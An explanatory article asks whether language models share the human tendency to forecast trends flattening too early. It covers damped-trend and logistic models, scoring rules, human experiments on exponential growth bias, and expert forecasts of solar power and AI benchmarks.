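# Do language models inherit the human bias toward predicting premature trend flattening?

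## What premature flattening means and how it is measured

Premature flattening is the forecasting error of expecting a trend to slow, stop or reverse sooner than it does, or sooner than the evidence warrants. Reviewing earlier experiments in *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) note that people who extend a series of numbers by judgment often make this error, forecasting below upward trends and above downward ones. People also tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Users now ask large language models to continue a sales series or predict when a technical advance will happen, so whether the models also flatten trends too early matters to anyone who plans around their answers.

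A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same question can yield different answers, so researchers usually ask it many times. Developers call a network with only this training a base model, and all it reliably does is continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Each model also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff complicates any test of forecasting. If the outcome came before it, the training data may already include the answer. If the trend is still running, the training data cover only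 the part of the curve before the cutoff, so the model lacks the rest unless someone supplies later data.

There are decent arguments both that language models inherit this bias and that they don't. Training text is full of human forecasts, and if those forecasts flatten trends too early, a model that imitates the text may do the same. But the text also contains actual outcomes, such as price tables, case counts, and decades of production statistics. A model that learned the statistical patterns in real series could forecast them better than the people who wrote about them.

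Experiments on related questions have had mixed results. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, all long since superseded, on sixteen classic psychology questions. On questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, the larger and newer models mostly gave the rational answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten, compared with two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, the larger and newer models answered more like humans and less rationally. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a model that overreacts to recent values in a series, much as human subjects do. Overreacting to recent values is different from flattening a trend and can be close to the opposite, and the formulas below show why.

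### Three formulas for a trend that fades

Suppose a series stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 per step. A straight-line forecast puts it at 150 after five steps. The damped trend shrinks each further step by a factor φ (phi) between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{x}_{t+h} = \ell + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b$$

Here ℓ is the current level, b the slope and h the number of steps ahead. With φ = 0.8 the increments are 8, 6.4, 5.12, about 4.1 and about 3.3, so the forecast for the fifth step is about 126.9. The forecast never passes ℓ + bφ/(1 − φ), which is 140 here, however large h is. At φ = 1 the formula gives a straight line, and at φ = 0 it gives no trend. A φ above 1 makes the growth exponential, which Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, considered "probably a dangerous option" for an automatic system. Modest changes in φ can greatly change long-range forecasts.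 The textbook chapter *Trend methods* usually restricts φ to values from 0.8 to 0.98, and at 0.98 the total forecast rise for the same series approaches 490 instead of 40.

Other series have no trend, only a long-run average to which they keep returning. The usual model of this mean reversion is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

$$x_{t+1} = \mu + \rho x_t + \text{noise}$$

The persistence ρ (rho) is the share of a deviation from the average that carries over to the next period, and the constant μ determines the average. If the average and μ are both 0, ρ is 0.4 and the current value is 10, the right forecast is 4 for the next period and 1.6 for the one after. A forecaster who believes that ρ is 0.7 predicts 7, then 4.9, and so overestimates how long the deviation will last. This error is over-extrapolation, not premature flattening. It is easy to make if the last few values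 are 1, 5 and 10, because the chart looks like a take-off and only someone who knows the process, or has watched it for a while, would expect it to fall back.

Saturation is the slowing of growth as a quantity nears a ceiling. The standard description is the logistic curve, which one gets by adding a braking term to exponential growth:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x \left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right), \qquad x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \frac{K - x_0}{x_0}\, e^{-rt}}$$

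K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and x₀ the starting value. While x is much smaller than K, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The increments grow until x reaches half of K, then shrink as the curve levels off.

The early part of a logistic curve reveals little about where the curve will level off. Suppose a series starts at 10 and would double every period if it had no ceiling. After three periods, it would reach 80 without a ceiling, about 79 with a ceiling of 10,000 and about 75 with a ceiling of 1,000. A little measurement noise would hide these differences. After ten periods, the values would be 10,240, about 5,060 and about 910. A forecaster who has only the first few points must therefore estimate the ceiling from other information, such as knowledge of the subject or experience with similar curves, and one who habitually sets it too low will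 predict flattening too early.

A series can also break from its earlier trend. An epidemic that has been growing by a constant percentage may turn down after a government intervenes, and the earlier case counts may contain no sign of the change. Forecasters call such a break a regime change. It causes the largest errors in forecasts of superlinear growth, meaning growth whose absolute increments keep getting larger, because the extrapolated values end up furthest above the actual ones.

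### When the flat forecast is the right one

Damping has a good forecasting record. Gardner and McKenzie tested it on 1,001 real series, mostly company sales, industry sales and macroeconomic figures. They held back the last values of each series, fitted models with damped and straight-line trends to the rest, and compared the forecasts with the values held back. One step ahead, the average error was nearly the same, at 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without. Eighteen steps ahead, it was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without, because the straight lines tended to overshoot.

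Damping had a smaller advantage in median error (8.4% against 8.8% for the straight line over all horizons), and at four and six steps ahead the straight line was very slightly better. Most of the benefit seems to have come from avoiding a minority of bad overshoots. Choosing φ separately for each series also mattered. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends, and the fitted model damped only about a fifth of them. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were far more erratic.

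A rival system in the same comparison, FORSYS, did not make that choice. It damped every trend, and damped noisier series more. At long range, it was among the best methods on the typical series. But when a strong trend continued, its forecasts fell well below the data, and a few enormous errors made its average accuracy poor. This premature flattening came from a fixed rule, not from human psychology.

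Results from later competitions were mostly similar. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) describes fitting the method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. The fitted trend was damped in 84% of the series, and in about half of those the damping was so strong that hardly any trend remained. Only about 12% had an undamped trend. Gardner helped invent the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but other researchers ran the competition, and he reports that a method called Theta beat his there. *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015) likewise found the damped trend just behind Theta. Theta's win is weaker evidence against flattening than it looks, because Theta also flattens trends, in effect projecting half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data.

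There are reasons to forecast a shallower trend beyond the patterns found in business data. Harvey and Reimers point out that growth tends to outrun the resources that sustain it, and they list cases where an S-curve fits, such as animal populations, tumours, energy consumption, the spread of technologies and charitable donations after a disaster. Noise is another reason. When a forecaster can estimate a slope only roughly, the forecast with the smallest expected error is a weighted average of that estimate and the usual slope for similar series. If the chart shows a rise of 10 per step, similar series rise by 2, and both deserve equal weight, the best forecast is a rise of 6 per step, even though this is shallower than the trend on the chart.

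None of this gives much guidance on a series that has grown by the same percentage for decades. Gardner himself warns that the damped trend may forecast too low when a series trends strongly. The competitions mainly tested forecasts of sales and economic statistics a few periods ahead, so their results are weak evidence of how soon progress in a technology should level out.

### What a bias needs to be measured against

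A forecast can therefore be flatter than the trend in the chart without being biased. To show bias, a researcher has to compare the forecast with a benchmark, and two kinds are suitable.

One benchmark is a process that the researcher has set up and so knows exactly. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, generated AR(1) series, showed people 40 past values and asked them to predict the next ones. With real economic forecasts, they argue, outsiders don't know what information the forecaster had, what process produced the numbers, or whether the forecaster was aiming at accuracy. The researchers control all three in the experiment, and they can calculate the best forecast from the formula. They also checked that an ordinary statistical fit to the displayed values comes close to the true process, so a shortage of data could not explain a large error.

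*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) applies the idea to richer settings by asking models about simulated worlds, which its designers can replay to find how often each outcome occurs. These worlds also avoid the knowledge-cutoff problem, because training text cannot contain the outcome of a world that did not exist yet.

However, a forecast can be wrong about a series from a known process without being irrational. Suppose a researcher generates a perfectly straight line and gives it to a model without saying where it came from, and the model bends its forecast downward. The forecast is wrong about that line, but it may still be a sensible prediction for an unlabelled series, given how real ones behave. Such an experiment measures how far the forecast is from the process that generated the data, but whether that error is irrational depends on what the forecaster had reason to expect.

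The other benchmark is a large collection of real outcomes not selected for how they turned out. Suppose that of 100 rising series, 80 level off and 20 keep going. Someone who forecasts a plateau every time is right in 80 cases. A study of only the 20 that kept going would count all of this person's forecasts as premature flattening, and a study of only crashes would make anyone who extrapolates look reckless. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) are open about this selection problem in *Is Capability a Liability?*. They tested language models on COVID-19 counts, US house prices and hyperinflations, all chosen because a break occurred. They then added measles counts from 1,339 seasons in individual US states between 1928 and 1962. They kept every season with adequate data, mild or severe, so the measles set is better evidence about a general bias.

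### From slopes to scores

The simplest measure of flattening is the slope of the forecast divided by the slope of the series shown. A ratio below 1 indicates trend damping, and a ratio above 1 indicates anti-damping. The damped forecast of 126.9 rises by about 5.4 per step, while the series rose by 10, so the ratio is 0.54.

For exponential growth, the choice of scale can change whether a forecast counts as damped. Take the series 10, 20, 40, 80 and a forecast of 120. The series rose by about 23 per step on average and the forecast rises by 40, so the ratio in absolute terms is 1.7 and the forecast is anti-damped. But the series doubled at each step, and a forecaster who recognized this would have predicted 160. In growth rates (the slope of the logarithm), the ratio is about 0.58, so the forecast is damped. Both calculations are correct, so a study that reports only one can mislead.

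For series without a trend, researchers estimate perceived persistence by regressing the forecasts on the latest observed value. The coefficient is the ρ that the forecasts imply. In the earlier example, a forecast of 7 from a current value of 10 implies a ρ of 0.7, while the true ρ is 0.4. For forecasts several periods ahead, researchers compare the coefficient with the true ρ raised to the number of periods, which for two periods is 0.4² = 0.16.

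Economists often use another statistic, the error-revision coefficient, which relates the forecast error (outcome minus forecast, in this literature) to the forecaster's last revision. A negative value counts as overreaction, because it means that forecasts that have just been raised tend to turn out too high. Afrouzi and colleagues prefer perceived persistence, partly because random noise in a forecast affects both the error and the revision, which can by itself make the coefficient negative. This problem should be fairly serious for language models, whose answers vary from one draw to the next, unless the researcher averages over many draws.

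Forecasters often give probabilities, not just a number. For yes-or-no questions, the common score is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from chance, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. *ForecastBench-Sim* estimates q from replays, so it can subtract that term and report only (p − q)², the excess Brier score.

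For a quantity, forecasters can give quantiles: values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. Merrill and colleagues ask for five, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Pinball loss grades each one. For a quantile forecast Q at probability q and an outcome y,

$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y - Q) & \text{if } y \ge Q \\ (1 - q)(Q - y) & \text{if } y < Q \end{cases}$$

The penalty for a 90% quantile of 200 is 9 points if the outcome is 210 and 1 point if it is 190, which gives the forecaster a reason to set the quantile at a value that 90% of outcomes fall below. The penalty per unit is lower when the quantile is too high, but a large overestimate can still lose many points. A forecaster who extrapolates fast growth to a 90% quantile of 5,000 loses 490 points if the outcome is 100.

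The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades the whole distribution at once:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

F(z) is the probability that the forecast assigns to an outcome of z or less, and the second term is 1 from the actual outcome upward and 0 below it. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", so CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, as *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains. Averaging pinball losses over a finer and finer grid of quantiles also approaches CRPS, up to a constant factor. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is the absolute error. CRPS can reward a forecaster for expressing uncertainty. If the outcome is 150, a forecast of 140 scores 10, while a forecast that puts half the probability on 140 and half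 on 160 scores 5, where lower is better.

The Brier score, pinball loss and CRPS are all proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the rule, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that an epidemic will pass 1,000 cases, but one's 90% quantile is 5,000 cases and the other's is 5 million. If cases collapse to 200, their Brier scores on that question are identical, while their CRPS values are very different. In long-range forecasts of a simulated world, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable language models tended to do better than weaker ones by the Brier score but worse by CRPS.

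These scores all ignore the direction of the error. Suppose four rising series all end at 150, and one forecaster predicts 140 each time while another predicts 140, 160, 140 and 160. Both have an average absolute error of 10 and an average CRPS of 10. The signed error, forecast minus outcome, averages −10 for the first forecaster, who is always too low, and 0 for the second, who errs equally in both directions. But pooling series on which a model overshoots with series on which it undershoots can bring the average signed error near zero and hide both biases, so it is best calculated separately for each type of series.

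The meaning of an error's sign depends on the question. A forecast that is too flat has a negative error on a rising series and a positive error on a falling one. When the forecast is a date, a positive error means the forecaster underestimated progress. For example, a forecaster who expected an advance in 2030 and saw it arrive in 2025 has an error of +5 years. The selection problem also applies to dates, where it is easy to overlook, because a researcher can score only the advances that have already happened. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2030 for ten advances, of which five arrive in 2025 and five in 2035. The average error over all ten is zero, but a researcher scoring the forecasts in 2026 has only the first five, and each of those forecasts is five years too late.

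## How people extend a series of numbers

In a typical trend-damping experiment, a researcher generates a series with a steady trend, adds random noise, and asks people to predict the next few values. The researcher can then extend the trend line and compare the forecasts with it. Eggleton (1982), Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) and Bolger and Harvey (1993) ran some of the early studies. According to Harvey and Reimers, participants usually worked through several series, some rising and some falling, and damped both kinds.

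The damping was stronger for noisier series, and stronger for falling series than for rising ones. The second difference may arise because most of the tasks presented the numbers as quantities such as sales and profits, and participants could reasonably expect managers to try to reverse a fall in profits but not a rise. Lawrence and Makridakis thought that damping in general "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense". Other researchers attributed it to a crude mental shortcut.

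### Three explanations and three experiments

One proposed shortcut is anchoring, in which forecasters start from a convenient number, usually the last value, and adjust it in the direction of the trend, but not far enough. If the last value is 100 and the series rises by 10 per period, they might predict 106 instead of 110.

Damping could also be an artefact of showing people several series. If participants pull their forecasts toward the average trend of the session, they will make steep trends too shallow. In a session that mixes rising and falling series, the average trend is close to flat, so they will damp nearly every trend. The remaining explanation, adaptation, is that people expect a series to behave like most series outside the laboratory, where growth usually slows eventually.

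Anti-damping, in which people extend shallow trends too steeply, is a good way to tell these explanations apart. Drifting toward an average or typical trend makes shallow slopes too steep, whereas moving too little from an anchor can only make a slope too shallow.

In their first experiment, Harvey and Reimers gave people charts of 50 past sales figures and asked them to click on the next eight. They drew the curves from one formula, where y is the height on the screen in pixels and x is the period:

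$$y = 50 + 300\left(\frac{x}{50}\right)^k$$

The series is a straight line when k = 1, accelerates when k is above 1, and slows down when k is below 1. Every curve reaches the same height at period 50. One group saw mostly gentle curves (k from 0.2 to 2.0) and the other saw only accelerating ones (k from 1.25 to 2.25), but both groups saw curves with k = 1.5 and k = 2.0. Each person forecast 20 charts and saw the actual values after each one.

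The 662 participants in the analysis underestimated the rise of most of the accelerating curves (damping) and overestimated the rise of the slowing ones (anti-damping). More noise strengthened both errors. People also gave higher forecasts for the two curves shared across groups when the other curves they saw were steeper. The group that saw only accelerating curves even anti-damped the gentlest one when it had little noise. Anchoring alone doesn't explain any of these results very well.

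The second experiment used straight lines and paid participants for accuracy, in case the unpaid volunteers had not tried hard. Of the 243 people in the analysis, some saw a shallow set of five lines and the others saw a steep set, with two lines common to both. The table shows the average forecast slope divided by the slope of the line presented, so values below 1 mean damping.

| Slope shown (pixels per period) | Shallow set, little noise | Shallow set, more noise | Steep set, little noise | Steep set, more noise |
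|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 2.00 | – | – |
| 1.4 | 1.26 | 1.34 | – | – |
| 2.2 | 1.05 | 1.04 | – | – |
| 3.0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| 3.8 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 4.6 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5.4 | – | – | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 6.2 | – | – | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The ratios between 0.95 and 1.05 are not reliably different from 1, and neither is the 0.93 for the noisier line in the shallow set. In the other cases, people damped the steep lines and anti-damped the shallow ones. With more noise, people continued a line with a slope of 3.0 at a slope of about 2.8 if it was among the steeper lines they saw, and about 3.5 if it was the shallowest.

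People damped straight lines fairly mildly, by at most about a fifth of the slope. The table also suggests that they relied less on the chart when it was noisier, roughly as a sensible forecaster would. With little noise, each extra pixel per period in the line's slope raised the forecast slope by about 0.75. With more noise, it raised the forecast slope by about 0.6 in the shallow set and 0.4 in the steep set.

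These two experiments can't separate the influence of a session's other charts from that of longer experience, so in the third each participant saw only one series. Damping should have disappeared if it came only from the mixture of charts, but people still damped the straight and accelerating series, apparently at least as much as in the first experiment. They also anti-damped the slowing series. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have adapted to the degrees of growth and decay common in their environment, and that a session's other charts are recent additions to that experience. Participants learned from the instructions that the trend was based on real ones from business forecasting, which probably encouraged them to draw on what they had seen before.

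The anti-damping in the third experiment is fragile, though. Harvey and Reimers excluded anyone who made an outlying forecast, and when they included all 450 people in the slowing condition, the effect was no longer significant. The damping of the other two kinds of series remained significant. This weakens their argument because a mixture of anchoring and drift toward the session's average could explain most of the first two experiments, and only anti-damping of a single series rules that mixture out. Adaptation still looks like the best single explanation, but the evidence doesn't rule out some anchoring as well.

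An older study also supports adaptation. Keren (1983) showed people in Canada and Israel a table of food prices that had grown exponentially over four years and asked them to forecast later prices. Both groups forecast too low, but the Israelis, who had lived with much higher inflation, underestimated by much less. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, objected to the mathematical model that Keren fitted to the answers and proposed one based on polynomials. This objection concerns how people misjudge growth and doesn't challenge the difference between the two countries. However, Canada and Israel differ in many ways besides inflation, which could also explain the result.

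If the adaptation explanation is right, forecasters pull every trend toward the growth they usually see. This should help on average, for the same reason that statistical damping does, but it goes wrong for unusual series. Suppose the usual growth is 2% a year and a forecaster gives it a quarter of the weight. A series growing by 1% gets a forecast of 1.25%, a harmless error, but a series growing by 40% gets a forecast of 30.5%. If growth continues at 40%, the series will be about 29 times as large after ten years, while the forecast will be about 14 times, roughly half the correct figure. Solar power and AI are obvious places to look for such errors.

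### Exponential growth bias

A forecaster may have good reasons to predict that a noisy sales trend will flatten. That prediction is harder to justify when the series follows an exact rule and the question rules out any interruption, and people make much larger errors in those cases.

In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or as graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

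Wagenaar and Sagaria also fitted a simple model to the answers. If a series multiplies by e^b each period, where e is about 2.718, people continue it as if the multiplier were

$$\alpha\, e^{\beta b}$$

An accurate forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1. Timmers and Wagenaar recount in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and about 0.04 for those who saw graphs. In their example, an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975, and the correct continuation for 1980 is 22,026. With α = 1, the model gives about 403 for β = 0.20 and about 181 for β = 0.04.

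These exact figures may be unreliable. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed", although other researchers increasingly cite it. Later experiments with other designs also found the underestimation, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on that study.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people do not extrapolate exponential series better when they have more data. They seem to apply a constant growth factor that is too small. The lack of improvement makes the bias harder to explain as sensible caution, because a cautious forecaster should trust the series more as it gets longer.

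People extend a growing series much more accurately when it is inverted so that it falls. For example, an economist can describe rising prices by how much petrol a dollar buys, which falls as prices rise. Timmers and Wagenaar tested 35 students on exponentially falling series and told them to assume that nothing would stop the trend. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. Falling series are probably easier because most of the change has already happened in the numbers shown, and the remaining values must lie between the last number and zero.

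The fitted values also show the pattern that Harvey and Reimers later found. For series starting near 1,000, the median student's α and β turn an annual fall of about 50% into one of about 37%, which is damping, and an annual fall of about 10% into one of about 13%, which is anti-damping. Each student saw 21 series, so a drift toward the session's average could also have produced this pattern.

Another group of students had to say when a series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980. Their answers were more accurate than the model fitted to the first group implied. Even the upper-quartile answers were only 1980 or 1982, depending on the starting size of the series. So people who badly misjudge a quantity may still judge reasonably well when it will reach a given level, at least for falling series.

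### Partly neglected compounding

Economists usually study the same bias with savings and loans, where the question states the interest rate and nobody has to infer a trend. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, propose that people partly neglect compounding, which means that they overlook some of the interest earned on earlier interest. For a constant interest rate i over T periods, a person believes that one dollar will grow to

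$$(1 + \alpha i)^T + (1 - \alpha)\, i\, T$$

Here α measures accuracy and is unrelated to the α in Wagenaar and Sagaria's model. The formula gives correct compound growth at α = 1 and a straight line, 1 + iT, at α = 0. In between, a share α of the interest compounds and the rest accumulates without earning interest.

One of their questions concerns $100 that grows by 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct final value is 100 × 1.1²⁰, or about $673. A person who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and gets $300. Someone with α = 0.53, the median in their study, gets 100 × (1.053²⁰ + 0.47 × 0.1 × 20), or about $375. This person accounts for some compounding, but their answer is still much closer to $300 than to $673.

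Levy and Tasoff put ten such questions to 569 people from a panel built to represent US households. They paid participants for accuracy, gave them a week, and didn't stop them from using calculators. A third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were almost exactly right. About three-quarters correctly answered that $100 at 4% becomes $104 after one period, so the problem wasn't basic arithmetic. α was uncorrelated with education. The 6% who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, which suggests that most of the others didn't think they needed one.

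Neglected compounding and trend damping are different errors, and they push forecasts of falling quantities in opposite directions. If a $100 asset loses 10% of its value each period, the dollar losses shrink over time, so a person who subtracts $10 every period will forecast too low a value. Levy and Tasoff found this error on questions with negative interest rates, where twice as many people underestimated the final value as overestimated it. A person who damps a falling trend instead forecasts too high a value, as most of the students with the falling number series did when the decline was steep. People seem to apply a stated rate linearly, and to understate a steep trend when they have to infer it from the data. Both errors make forecasts of rising series too low, so an experimenter who uses only rising series can't tell which one is responsible.

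### Growth rates and doubling times

How the question describes growth also matters. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele asked 227 people about a country with 974 infections (*Intuition and exponential growth*, 2021). Nearly all were students at Swiss universities, in subjects other than science, engineering and mathematics. One group read that infections grew by 26% per day, the other that they doubled every three days. The two rates are nearly the same, and both lead to about a million infections after 30 days.

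The median answer was 15,000 in the growth-rate group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group. In the first group, 90% of people answered too low, compared with 67% in the second. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day gives about 8,600, so the median answer in the growth-rate group was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct answer. Doubling times probably help because they replace 30 multiplications by 1.26 with ten doublings, which people can do in their heads.

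When growth was slower, stating it as a doubling time removed the bias at the median. Infections grew by 9% per day, or doubled every eight days, and the correct answer was about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000 among people given the growth rate and 15,000 among people given the doubling time.

Describing growth in doubling times instead of growth rates helped less with a question about policy. Schonger and Sele asked how many infections a country would avoid by slowing the spread from the fast rate to the slow one. The correct answer is about 985,000, nearly all of the cases. With growth rates, the median answer was 8,600 and 94% of people answered too low. With doubling times, the median was 82,000 and 87% answered too low. Most participants also gave a smaller number than the difference between their own answers to the fast-growth and slow-growth questions.

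Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it. In both groups, more than 80% said that most other participants would underestimate the growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* found around the same time that seeing real growth in the news didn't prevent the bias either. Participants estimated case totals for five days in March 2020 and understated the growth by 45.7% on average. They put the first three days too high and the last two too low, as happens when someone draws a nearly straight line through a curve.

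Charts can reduce the error by using a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal percentage changes and exponential growth is a straight line. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that estimates were much more accurate on such charts, and about right for growth rates around 31%. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and also found that the logarithmic scale helped. On ordinary scales, their participants underestimated noisy exponential growth but extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. This fits reasonably well with the mild damping of straight lines in Harvey and Reimers's second experiment, since people make large errors mostly on curves that bend upward.

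### Noisy series without a trend

People make the opposite kind of error when a series has no trend. Suppose each value is an independent random draw around an average of 50, and the latest is 70. The best forecast for the next value is 50, but Harvey and Reimers note that people forecast a value between the latest one and the average, perhaps 60. That forecast implies a persistence (ρ) of 0.5, when the true ρ is 0. Eggleton, and Bolger and Harvey, observed this error in some of the same studies that established trend damping, and Afrouzi and colleagues found similar overreaction in their experiments with AR(1) series.

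Adaptation may explain this error too. In most real series, such as temperatures, prices or sales, high values tend to follow high values. Someone used to such series will expect more high values after a high one, even when the data don't support it. Reimers and Harvey (2011) offered this explanation for the results of their own experiments on series without a trend.

People therefore flatten steep trends, especially exponential growth, but they exaggerate shallow ones and read too much into random movements. A language model that has picked up human forecasting habits should make all of these errors, so testing it on only one type of series could easily hide the resemblance or misrepresent the direction of the bias.

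## People's record on technology trends

Most of the people in those experiments were students or members of the public who had little more than a short series to work from. Specialists who forecast a technology know much more about it, and their reports are among the texts that language models learn from.

### Solar power

The best-known example comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2010 edition projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around January 2015 and had roughly 2,000 GW by the end of 2024, about eleven times the projection. Later editions started from higher totals but still projected roughly flat yearly installations. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, installations stayed close to their 2017 level of about 100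 GW a year for two decades. By 2023 the world was installing more than 400 GW a year.

If yearly installations stay constant, total capacity grows linearly. So the IEA kept projecting roughly linear growth, even though capacity had been growing by a large percentage every year.

The IEA replies that these were policy scenarios, not forecasts. Its main scenario describes what would happen if governments carried out the policies they had already adopted or announced. If a subsidy was due to expire, installations could level off in the scenario even if the analysts expected a renewal. So part of the error comes from changes in policy rather than bad judgment.

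The IEA's explicit five-year forecasts for renewable energy have been too cautious. In December 2022 it raised its forecast of capacity growth by almost 30% compared with the year before, its largest upward revision until then. Forecasts of cost were too cautious as well. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Assumptions about policy are unlikely to explain an error that large.

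However, the solar case is famous partly because the projections failed so badly, so it has the selection problem described earlier. Energy experts have also greatly overestimated growth. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have several thousand gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had about 350.

### AI benchmarks and revenue

Forecasts of AI progress are better evidence in one respect, because people wrote down numbers for several quantities before knowing which forecasts would be badly wrong. Many of these forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a score.

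Forecasters were much too cautious in the early contests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

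Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Around the end of 2024, 421 people told the AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, where they expected several measures to stand a year later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the median answers with the outcomes. The last column of the table shows the rise that the median respondent expected as a percentage of the actual rise, so a value below 100% means the forecast was too low.

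| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
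| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The starting values are slightly misleading because OpenAI's o3 model raised some of them during the survey, including FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. Respondents overestimated the gain on SWE-bench Verified by a larger proportion if it is measured from 71.7%, since they expected another 16 points and the actual gain was 9.

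In their written reasons, some Cybench respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend and simply said that the problems looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast a score near a practical ceiling of about 90%. Their model of saturation was sensible, but they expected the score to reach its ceiling sooner than it did, which is nearly the reverse of the IEA's mistake.

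The revenue forecast also started from too low a value. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, so better data would have removed only about a fifth of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone had expected.

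These respondents were not typical of experts or the public. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, their revenue forecasts were far below the true figure. But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. People who expect fast technical progress may overestimate how much everyone else will notice it.

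When a bounded score rises quickly, a small error of timing can also look like a large error of judgment. FrontierMath has a separate set of research-level problems called Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the model also solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If the score followed a logistic curve from July 2025 to September 2026, it rose by about 12 percentage points a month in the middle. A forecast that had the right curve but placed it three months late would have been more than 30 points too low at that stage, but nearly perfect a year later.

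### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a useful check because it predicted that progress would accelerate. In it, AI systems take over programming at a leading company and then develop into superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so roughly eight months of predicted progress took twelve.

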